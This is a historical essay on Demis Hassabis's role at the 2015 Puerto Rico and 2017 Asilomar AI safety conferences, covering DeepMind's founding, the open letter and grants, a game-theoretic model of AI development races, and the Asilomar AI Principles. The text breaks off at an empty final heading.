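# Demis Hassabis at the Puerto Rico (2015) and Asilomar (2017) AI safety conferences

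## Hassabis, DeepMind and the January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and neuroscientist who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and still heads it, now as part of Google. In January 2015 he helped organise a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where people who build AI met people who feared it could end in catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit less than a year old, hosted the meeting. FLI held a second conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and Hassabis spoke there too. Many guests at both meetings worried about a race to build powerful AI first, which would give each developer a reason to cut safety work to save time.

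Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities; the conference programmes use the phrase "human-level AI". Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. Some researchers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, because an AI as able as its designers could take over the work of improving AI, and each version would be better than the last at making the next one. They call this rapid rise an intelligence explosion. It would leave little time to correct mistakes, so those who expect it want early work on AI safety, which means keeping AI systems under control and doing what people intend.

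### DeepMind and its worried investors

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and then a video game designer before he began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London in 2005. There, in 2009, he met Shane Legg, a New Zealander whose doctoral research dealt with theoretical models of superintelligent machines. The two founded DeepMind in November 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, whom Hassabis had known since his school days. Hal Hodson (2019) reports in *DeepMind and Google* that the company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Its main method was reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with almost no information about a game, tries moves, and adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow.

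Hassabis had first presented the company in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a California conference named after the intelligence explosion and what would follow it. According to Hodson, he had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with the investor Peter Thiel, who funded the event. Thiel, who went on to supply £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million, was also the biggest donor to the Singularity Institute, where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI would by default turn out badly for humanity. DeepMind's early money therefore came from a circle already arguing about whether its goal was dangerous. Thiel did not share the alarm, and had said in 2009 that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive.

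Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, did share it. He talked with Yudkowsky for four hours in March 2009 and became convinced that the argument deserved serious attention. In his Puerto Rico talk, which the Future of Life Institute has published, Tallinn said he then looked for AI companies that ought to hear the argument, and in early 2011 approached Hassabis after seeing him present his research at a conference. Their conversation led Tallinn to invest in DeepMind and then join its board. He called this approach "invest-to-be-heard" and later tried it with a second AI company, Vicarious.

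Tallinn recalled a lunch during his years on DeepMind's board when Hassabis passed him an iPad with a video of the company's game-playing program. The program had taught itself the Atari game Breakout and worked out that it could win by sending the ball behind the wall of bricks. Tallinn admired it as a technologist, but he also saw it as a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin, with a sudden display of an unexpected ability. He was nonetheless satisfied that the concerns he and a fellow investor, Luke Nosek of Thiel's firm Founders Fund, had raised did "resonate with the deepmind team".

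Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, talked with Hassabis about AI in 2012 and invested in DeepMind. *Book review*, a post on the web forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, recounts that Musk tried to buy the company in early 2014 and that Hassabis turned him down in favour of Google. By Mallaby's account, Musk allegedly wanted to safeguard DeepMind for humanity and was still bitter about the refusal a year later, around the time of the Puerto Rico meeting, where he and Hassabis both spoke.

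Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million, and the founders attached safety conditions to the sale. Hodson reports that in the year before the purchase the two sides signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London had drafted. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might be created, so Google could not take it over unilaterally. One of Hodson's sources said all three founders sat on the board, but neither company has published its membership.

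It is hard to judge from outside how firm this protection was. The terms of the contract come from an anonymous source familiar with the deal, and DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about it. The board was public knowledge in 2014, when 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* relayed the news from a profile in *MIT Technology Review*. But the agreement covered a technology that DeepMind had not yet built, so it was still untested in January 2015. Safety does not seem to have decided the choice of buyer either. Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook because its head, Mark Zuckerberg, did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The *Book review* concludes that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it promised enough computing power. According to the same review, Suleyman was the founder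 who pressed hardest for an ethics and safety board.

### The idea of a single project

Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion has a particular reason to fear a race between laboratories. A laboratory with a close rival may lose its lead if it stops for several months to test a system, so both are tempted to skip the tests. One way to avoid this is for a single project, called a singleton in this debate, to develop superintelligence without rivals, so that it can take as long as the safety work requires.

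Mallaby reports that Hassabis found this attractive. In a passage that the *Book review* quotes, he writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a singleton offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to concentrate on producing a safe superintelligence. Mallaby traces this idea to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb at a secret site in New Mexico, and to the space station in the *Ender* novels, whose gifted young hero Hassabis strongly identified with. The idea came up in conversation "periodically", which suggests a recurring hope more than a worked-out plan.

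Mallaby is a good source on this point because his book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. But his account is a biographer's summary written about a decade later.

The idea also has a weakness. A singleton removes the pressure of competition only if the other able researchers join it, and they will join only if they trust whoever is in charge. In early 2015 the natural candidate for the single project was DeepMind, which had Google's money and computers, so the plan Hassabis thought safest would also have left him at or near the centre. Musk, who had tried and failed to buy the company, had little reason to accept that, and before the end of the year he had helped to found a rival laboratory, OpenAI.

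### The meeting of 2 to 5 January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called its conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the goal as identifying research that could increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that Tallinn had co-founded, supplied the funding and organisational support. The organisers did not make the event public until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a LessWrong post from shortly afterwards.

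DeepMind had an unusually large part in organising the meeting. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman held three of the eleven seats on the scientific organising committee. A fourth member, Peter Norvig, was director of research at Google. Microsoft had one member, Eric Horvitz, and the rest came from universities, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had written the standard AI textbook with Norvig, and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded FLI. Tallinn told the guests that DeepMind had been "instrumental" in organising the event, and took this as evidence that the safety concerns had taken hold there. He had invested in the company and spent years pressing those concerns on it, so he had some reason to view the result favourably, but the committee's membership supports his claim about DeepMind's role.

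The group photograph shows nearly 80 people. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) show how much some of their professional backgrounds differed. They describe Hassabis as a vice president of engineering who "leads Google's general AI efforts". Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, also attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, then a Google research scientist working on neural networks. Those worried about AI included Yudkowsky and several colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the Singularity Institute under its new name), and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had appeared the year before. There were also economists, lawyers, a moral psychologist and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had argued in a 1993 essay that superhuman AI would end "the human era".

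Bringing these groups into one hotel was an achievement, because many AI researchers found the fear of superintelligence slightly embarrassing. In November 2015, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reported that many prominent researchers still regarded Bostrom's basic views as implausible, or as a distraction from AI's nearer-term benefits and dilemmas. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had called the fear a "Frankenstein complex".

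The programme began on Saturday 3 January with survey talks on law, economics, human-level AI and the long-term future, followed by an afternoon on jobs and the economy. Hassabis spoke on the Sunday morning, in a session called "Creating human-level AI: how and when?" The other speakers were Dileep George, co-founder of Vicarious, and Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The organisers asked the speakers whether human-level AI would happen, when, and whether it would come from engineering, copying a whole brain in software, or something else. They told the speakers to leave three topics for the afternoon: what would happen after human-level AI arrived, whether machines would have goals, and ethics.

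The afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", took up those postponed questions. Its speakers were Bostrom, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, Tallinn and Musk. Legg represented DeepMind on the panel, alongside Yudkowsky, Vinge and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. Hassabis's assigned subject was therefore methods and dates. The danger of a race fit more naturally into the afternoon session, where he had no listed role, although he may well have joined the general discussion. The conference closed on Monday with a session on law and ethics.

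Because of the conference's confidentiality rule, there is no public record of what Hassabis said in his talk. The Chatham House Rule lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting as long as they do not reveal who said it. FLI's rule was stricter: it promised that nobody's talks or statements would be shared outside the meeting without that person's permission. It also kept the press out. Galef (2015) noted in *AI Conference* a week later that most speakers had agreed to post their talks. FLI's programme links to slides from George and Mitchell, but not from Hassabis or Musk.

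Tallinn's text is the best surviving evidence of how the guests discussed competition. He compared AI development to launching a rocket, where the crew must first maximise acceleration but must gradually make steering its main concern. He argued that steering AI was difficult because its development was spread across the world and nobody controlled it alone. This made it a coordination problem like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. He took the point from "Meditations on Moloch", an essay by Scott Siskind that treats arms races and global warming as examples of the same problem. As remedies he offered a "culture of care" inside AI organisations, closer ties between safety researchers and AI developers, and great caution about politics, which he called "a very blunt instrument". He proposed no agreement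 among companies. He assumed there would be many developers and asked how to coordinate them, whereas a singleton would remove the need for coordination.

### What the founders put in print

The nearest evidence for Hassabis's own views at the time is a short essay, *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015), which he wrote with Legg and Suleyman for the online magazine Edge. They were answering the magazine's annual question to a large group of scientists and writers, which for 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?" They wrote that they had long been "standing up for the idea" that the safety and ethics of AI deserve serious thought. They argued that the benefits would be vast but would depend on people applying the technology with care.

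Most of the essay is about the pace of progress. The founders wrote that the long "AI winter" of low funding and low expectations was over, but that some people had become too optimistic and were predicting that human-level AI might be just around the corner. "It's not," they wrote. Hard technical problems remained, and solving them would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plentiful computing power. They thought the doomsday images in the media were equally exaggerated. Because progress would be slow, they expected researchers to have some time to deal with "the many subtle safety and ethical questions that will arise".

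This is a milder position than Bostrom's or Tallinn's, and it depends heavily on the forecast. If a generation of work lies ahead, safety research can develop alongside the technology, and laboratories have no urgent need to agree on anything. Faster progress would remove that time. The essay does not mention races, cooperation between companies, or the singleton idea.

That silence is weak evidence of what the founders thought privately, because they were writing for the general public as executives of a Google subsidiary. Hodson reports that DeepMind believed it had to proceed carefully so as not to scare people with the prospect of AGI. The essay shows what the three founders were willing to say together in public, which is compatible with Mallaby's account of what Hassabis said in private about the secluded research centre.

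### The open letter and the grants

The meeting's most visible product was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explains that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." An attached document lists research priorities in fields ranging from economics, law and philosophy to computer security and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves as intended).

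Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed the open letter early. A participant's note on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's institute at Oxford, records that the letter circulated at the conference. In his talk, scheduled for 4 January, Tallinn already thanks the guests who had signed and includes DeepMind among the signatories. By 11 January, when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced the letter, it had over 70 signatories, including all three DeepMind founders. The total later passed 11,000.

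Signing the letter committed Hassabis to little. The letter never mentions superintelligence, catastrophe or a race, though it does describe the commercial pressure that could feed a race. Once AI becomes economically valuable, even small improvements in performance are worth large sums of money, which draws in more investment. The letter calls this "a virtuous cycle". Such wording allowed people who disagreed about nearly everything else to sign. Yudkowsky signed, and so did Etzioni, who had mocked the fear of machine intelligence. The range of signatories made safety a respectable subject for mainstream researchers, but it also means that the letter is not evidence of how worried any one of them was.

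On 15 January CSER (2015) announced that Musk was giving $10 million for a worldwide programme of research grants, which FLI would run. Musk gave the signatures as his reason. In a statement reproduced in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." FLI singled out DeepMind's founders among the signatories when it explained the gift, so Hassabis's name helped, in a small way, to persuade Musk, who already resented him.

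FLI received nearly 300 applications and on 1 July 2015 announced awards to 37 teams, worth about $7 million. Musk's gift covered $6 million of this first round, at a fixed $2 million a year for three years, and FLI kept the remaining $4 million of his gift for later. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose staff had concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, contributed $1,186,000 to the round. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy review the first round of applications.

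The largest award mentioned in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* was $1.5 million for an AI policy centre to be run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. The other 36 projects averaged a little over $150,000 each. One $136,000 project studied how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". Three developed ways for AI systems to learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Another, led by Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, studied how a system could detect situations its designers had not foreseen.

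These sums were small beside the $600 million that Google had paid for DeepMind a year earlier, but Open Philanthropy considered this the first formal call for proposals in the field and valued it largely as a way to attract academics. It also noted that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, which DeepMind had used to build its Atari player) was "somewhat under-represented" among the funded projects. FLI had advised finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, perhaps because the grants seemed too small to justify the effort of applying.

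## What Hassabis said at Asilomar in January 2017

FLI's second conference, "Beneficial AI 2017", ran from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, on the central California coast. Geneticists had met there in 1975 to discuss whether their work might harm the world. Just before the conference, FLI held a two-day workshop for its grant recipients.

Hassabis came with a much stronger reputation than he had in Puerto Rico. In January 2016 DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the European champion at the board game Go by five games to none. In March it defeated Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade. Metz (2018) recalls in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that even top researchers had thought this was ten years away. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, had called such a machine unlikely two weeks before DeepMind unveiled it. The founders'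 2015 essay had counted on slow progress to leave time for safety questions, but their own program showed that experts could be badly wrong about the pace, at least on one hard problem.

DeepMind had a smaller part in organising this meeting. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a seven-member scientific committee that included Peter Norvig of Google but none of DeepMind's founders. All three founders spoke: Suleyman on a panel about automation and work, Legg in a talk and a panel on superintelligence, and Hassabis in a talk and two panels. OpenAI, the laboratory Musk had helped to found after Puerto Rico, sent Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, among others. People who worked for the likely competitors were now present when speakers discussed a race between laboratories.

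The organizers again discouraged guests from reporting who had said what, but most speakers allowed FLI to publish their videos. FLI never posted Hassabis's 2015 slides, but this time he agreed to the release of his talk and both his panels.

Hassabis appeared three times, all on Saturday 7 January. He gave the first talk of the morning session, "Creating human-level AI", before LeCun and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who worked at Google. He and LeCun then joined a panel with researchers from universities, IBM, Apple and the Allen Institute, including Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and the sceptic Oren Etzioni. The organisers asked participants in this session whether, when and how human-level AI would happen, much as they had in 2015. They also asked which obstacles remained, and how to make future systems do what people want "without crashing, malfunctioning or getting hacked". In Puerto Rico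 they had told the builders of AI to leave goals and ethics for the afternoon, but at Asilomar they included a safety question in the builders' own session. In the afternoon Hassabis also joined the panel on what would follow human-level AI.

### The superintelligence panel

Hassabis made his recorded remarks on cooperation during the afternoon panel, "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?", which Max Tegmark moderated. The other panelists were Musk, Bostrom, Kurzweil, Tallinn, Stuart Russell, Bart Selman, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris.

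The main written version of what Hassabis said at Asilomar is the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, a loose transcription. It quotes Musk as saying that we are heading to superintelligence "or civilization is destroyed", while Metz quotes him as saying "either superintelligence or civilization ending". The meaning is the same but the wording differs, so Hassabis's quoted remarks are best read as close paraphrase. The association favours international oversight of AI, and its headline implies more agreement on this among the panellists than its quotations show.

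Tegmark opened with quick questions that the panellists could answer with yes, no or "it's complicated". Hassabis, Bostrom and Kurzweil all said yes when asked whether superintelligence was possible. By Metz's account, one panellist after another said yes until Musk said "No", and the room laughed because everyone knew he thought it both possible and very dangerous. The Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* places Musk's joke at the next question, whether superintelligence would actually happen. Hassabis and Kurzweil again said yes. Bostrom said "probably", and Harris added that only a catastrophe or world-changing event would prevent it.

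They differed more on how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Musk thought that once a machine matched the most inventive human, it might be "only a matter of days" before it was smarter than all of humanity. 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) reports that everyone else settled on years, which would include Hassabis. According to Big Think, Kurzweil predicted a long controversy over whether a machine really qualified as AGI, and thought that by the time it ended, people would realise that AGI had been around for a few years. Selman expected machines to pass humans in some areas well before others.

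The speed matters for cooperation because, if the step takes days, any agreement among laboratories has to be in force before anyone reaches human-level AI. If it takes years, developers could see what was coming and still have time to negotiate, though one of them would already hold a valuable lead.

Tegmark then asked about slowing down. Kurzweil thought a slower transition might be better, but doubted that technologists alone could secure a good outcome, since a perfectly safe AI could still serve a totalitarian government. Bostrom said it would be great if the transition went slowly but found it "very hard to see how it could". Hassabis, who was more hopeful, suggested that the most capable developers should agree on safety protocols or procedures, or agree that they ought to verify their systems even if that took three years. "I think that would be a good thing," he said.

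When the discussion turned to what people should work on now, Hassabis named "the coordination problem". He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety because it does not add to a system's capability and may even hold it back a bit. He expected this to be a big global issue, and a hard one once national governments were involved. He also thought people had given too little attention to how many advanced AI systems there should be and who should set their goals.

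Musk instead wanted AI to be available to everyone, and a fast connection between brains and computers so that people could keep up with machines. He quoted Lord Acton's remark that freedom consists in the distribution of power and despotism in its concentration. Bostrom, by contrast, thought a slow transition most likely if only one developer was in a position to get there first. Hassabis's proposal lies between these two arrangements, with a handful of leading developers who remain separate but follow common rules.

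### Why rivals would cut safety, and what could stop them

Hassabis made the argument in a few spoken sentences. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Making an AI system safe takes time and adds little to what the system can do.
2. Developers who believe that arriving first matters greatly will be tempted to skip that work when a rival is close.
3. One developer cannot remove the temptation by being careful, because a careful developer may simply lose to a careless one.
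4. The leading developers should therefore agree on safety procedures that bind them all, even if checking a system takes years.

Some of the political scientists and lawyers at the conference reasoned in the same way, according to Scott Siskind's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). In Puerto Rico, Tallinn had cited Siskind's essay on arms races. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) restates almost unchanged the argument's first premise, that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety.

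That premise is plausible but too simple, because some safety work is also ordinary engineering. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter argues that a system won't work well if useless or malign programs thrive inside it, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent that. The premise is strongest for precautions that protect outsiders against rare disasters, such as a long period of testing before release. Hassabis's three years of verification is such a precaution, since it would delay a product and mostly benefit people other than its maker.

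The fourth step is difficult in practice because someone must decide who counts as a leading developer. A few laboratories could agree at a conference in California, but a developer outside the agreement would gain from their delay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It adds that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The Asilomar guests faced a version of this problem. Siskind writes that they were mostly Americans and Europeans, some with good government connections, and realised that they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers.

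Hassabis may not have thought the matter urgent. In 2018 he told Metz that Musk's views and Zuckerberg's opposite views were both extreme. He wanted to use "the downtime, when things are calm" to prepare for "the decades to come". At Asilomar, Harris had warned against taking comfort from such long timelines. He said that fifty or a hundred years is reassuring only to someone who knows how long it takes to build the technology safely, and that nobody knows this.

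### Bostrom's case for a comfortable lead

Bostrom agreed that a race was dangerous, but he thought the speed of AI progress was "a fairly hard variable to change very much" because such large forces were pushing on it. He thought it more promising to make sure that whoever got there first had enough of a lead to slow down for a few months during the transition. He had also proposed this in his talk that afternoon. He could imagine a properly slow transition only if there was a single potential leader who could stop and think. This is close to the singleton that Hassabis, according to his biographer, had privately found attractive.

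Hassabis's proposal requires the other developers' consent, while Bostrom's requires only that they be far enough behind, which makes it possible even among developers who distrust each other. But a laboratory that takes Bostrom's advice has a reason to move as fast as it can until the final stage, and so do its rivals, which means that seeking a lead can itself intensify the race. A lead of a few months would also be too short for the three years of checking that Hassabis had in mind. If checking really takes that long, the leader needs either an enormous lead or an agreement with the other developers.

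Bostrom's pessimism about changing the pace has since drawn objections. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that racing may be warranted for someone whose opponent is certain to race, but calls that certainty implausible and points out that each side can influence what the other does. It also argues that being first may bring a less decisive advantage than it seems. Both points favour Hassabis, since developers will accept delay more readily if they think their rivals can be persuaded and that being first brings less advantage.

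### A model of the race

Bostrom had already helped to model the problem mathematically. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

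The higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1. That is enough for the least skilled team to tie with the most skilled team taking full care if µ is 1, but it hardly helps if µ is 10.

The last variable is enmity, *e*. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI no better than a disaster.

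Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability. If both have chosen the same safety level *s* and one lowers it by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, here ε. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, here *s*, so the expected gain is ε × *s*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases lowering *s* adds ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/2. The gain exceeds the loss as long as *s* is above ½, so both teams keep lowering *s* until it reaches ½, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

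The same example supports the third step of Hassabis's argument. If one team chooses complete safety while the other stays at one half, the careful team wins only one time in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. If both choose complete safety, each still wins half the time and the risk disappears. Each team's expected payoff then doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5, so both would benefit from a binding agreement.

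It also explains why Hassabis was right to mention verification. If both teams promise complete safety but nobody checks, each still has a small incentive to cheat. By secretly cutting its safety level to 0.82, one team can raise its payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54. The honest team's payoff then drops to 0.33, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to about 12%.

The results also depend on what the teams know. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, while with public information it knows every team's. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example above and then changes one feature at a time.

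| Case | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ doubled to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The model's strongest support for Hassabis is its finding that less enmity always lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, and they say such coordination could support agreements to avoid the equilibrium altogether.

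More teams usually raise the risk, which counts against Musk's hope of spreading AI widely. Under private information, however, only the weaker teams take risks, so more teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot, because a weak team is less likely to win. With enmity of 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Otherwise the advice is to merge teams, and a commenter in *AI arms race* concluded from this that we should hope for a monopoly rich enough to absorb most AI researchers.

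Under public information, the formula for the winner's safety level also gives Bostrom's margin. The leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises it to 0.6. The leader can take more care when its rival is far behind or would mind losing less, so more cooperation can make up for a smaller lead, and a larger lead can make up for less cooperation.

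However, the model has each team choose its safety level once and keep it to the end, which leaves out the later change in caution that both men cared about. Another commenter in the same discussion objects that a laboratory may become much more careful if its leaders come to believe that their current work could be catastrophic. Bostrom's plan to slow down during the transition depends on such a change. The model also fixes the scale of harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence to exceed the value of winning safely, and argues that self-interest could then lead countries towards a moratorium. In that case, even rivals who dislike each other might accept Hassabis's delay.

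### Whether rivals should know how close they are

Most surprisingly, the risk in every row of the table is lowest when teams know nothing, not even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. A public success such as AlphaGo gives everyone a better idea of who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that when enmity is high, teams might do better to keep their private knowledge secret, though they concede that secrecy can hinder trust and therefore agreements.

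That would be awkward for Hassabis, because laboratories can hardly verify one another's systems without learning about them. But the result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* relaxes this assumption by varying how decisive a small lead is. Once rivals know one another's capabilities, those who are far apart compete less, while those who are close may start cutting corners. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are highly decisive. When they are less decisive, the first effect outweighs the second and openness makes everyone better off.

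The case for sharing therefore depends on how much a slight lead is worth. Musk and the rest of the panel had disagreed about this when they guessed at days or years. If a week's lead could be decisive, telling a rival that it is a week behind is dangerous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes how a developer that shares safety test results before releasing a model may tip off competitors about its next product, and they may rush out their own and spend less time on safety. High thresholds for what developers report would limit the problem, since a rival could then learn that a system had crossed a danger line without learning in detail how capable it was.

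## The Asilomar AI Principles and the promise to avoid races

The Asilomar guests also agreed on the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which FLI published within a month of the conference. One principle deals with the danger Hassabis raised on the panel, that rival developers would cut corners on safety. Hassabis and people from competing laboratories signed the list.

### How the guests chose the principles

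The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers first read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI. They made a long list of views on how people should manage the technology, then condensed it by looking for overlaps. Before the conference, they surveyed the guests, who suggested improvements and additional principles, and revised the list heavily.

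At Asilomar, small groups went through the revised list. They improved the wording, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. FLI then asked all the attendees which versions they supported. At least 90% of attendees supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

The threshold was so high that little more than a tenth of the guests could block a principle. This favoured wording broad enough to suit both Musk and the sceptic Oren Etzioni. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, told Gizmodo that the difficulty was setting standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity". Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* reproduces the remark.

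CSER says its researchers and advisers helped develop the principles, but FLI does not credit any individual with a particular principle in its account. The resemblance between the principle on races and Hassabis's remarks is therefore not evidence that he wrote it.

### What the principles cover

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains 23 principles in three groups. "Research Issues" has five on the aims, funding and culture of research. "Ethics and Values" has 13, on subjects ranging from safety and privacy to human control and autonomous weapons. "Longer-term Issues" has five on AI far more capable than any that existed in 2017.

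The research culture principle calls for "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers but makes no one responsible for achieving them. Lin saw it as the foundation for avoiding races. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes him as saying "you've got to develop the culture first" before people will cooperate.

The "capability caution" principle is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts do not agree on any. It leaves open when AI might reach a given level of capability. Hassabis, who had said on the panel that superintelligence would happen, could accept the principle as easily as someone who thought only that superintelligence had not been ruled out.

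The principle on recursive self-improvement addresses the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. It requires developers to apply "strict safety and control measures" to any system that can improve or copy itself in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or numbers. It is one of only three principles containing the word "must", but it permits people to build such systems.

The common good principle reserves superintelligence for "widely shared ethical ideals" and the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". It does not restrict who may build superintelligence, so both the secluded single project that Hassabis had imagined and Musk's plan to spread AI widely could satisfy it. This breadth made the principle easier to sign, but it did not address the disagreement between the two men.

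### The wording on races

The race avoidance principle reads, in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Unlike most of the other principles, it usefully names who should act. But "teams developing AI systems" includes a small university group as well as DeepMind, and the principle gives no way to identify the few developers whose cooperation matters most.

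It also does not specify any safety standards. Two years later, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) still found little regulation or industry self-regulation aimed at AI, and very limited means of measuring how much harm a system might do. A laboratory could therefore choose low standards, meet them and truthfully say that it had cut no corners.

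The principle gives nobody the job of checking compliance and sets no consequence for a breach. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, told Conn that cooperation would be difficult to police "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle". The principle includes neither the verification nor the delay that Hassabis had suggested on the panel. It lets laboratories race as fast as they like as long as they keep to their safety standards.

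A separate principle, "AI Arms Race", is that people should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The weapons themselves are the danger, and the main competitors are armed forces. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, told the Future of Life Institute that this race was already happening with "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians. The race avoidance principle covers any AI system, including a medical one, that its makers test too little because of competition. A company could refuse all weapons work and still rush out an unsafe system, or it could build weapons with great care. Google's 2025 change of policy on weapons is therefore relevant to the arms race principle and not to race avoidance.

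### What Hassabis's signature meant

Hassabis signed the principles, as did Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Musk. The Future of Life Institute listed 5,720 signatures in May 2026. The total was the same in June 2023, when the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) broke it down into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others.

The Future of Life Institute invites people to sign the principles to "demonstrate your support". By signing, Hassabis therefore publicly endorsed them, but neither he nor DeepMind took on an enforceable duty. He knew of a stronger kind of commitment from DeepMind's contract with Google. Still, his signature gave rivals some evidence of his intentions and everyone else a standard for judging his later conduct.

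### Objections from signatories and outsiders

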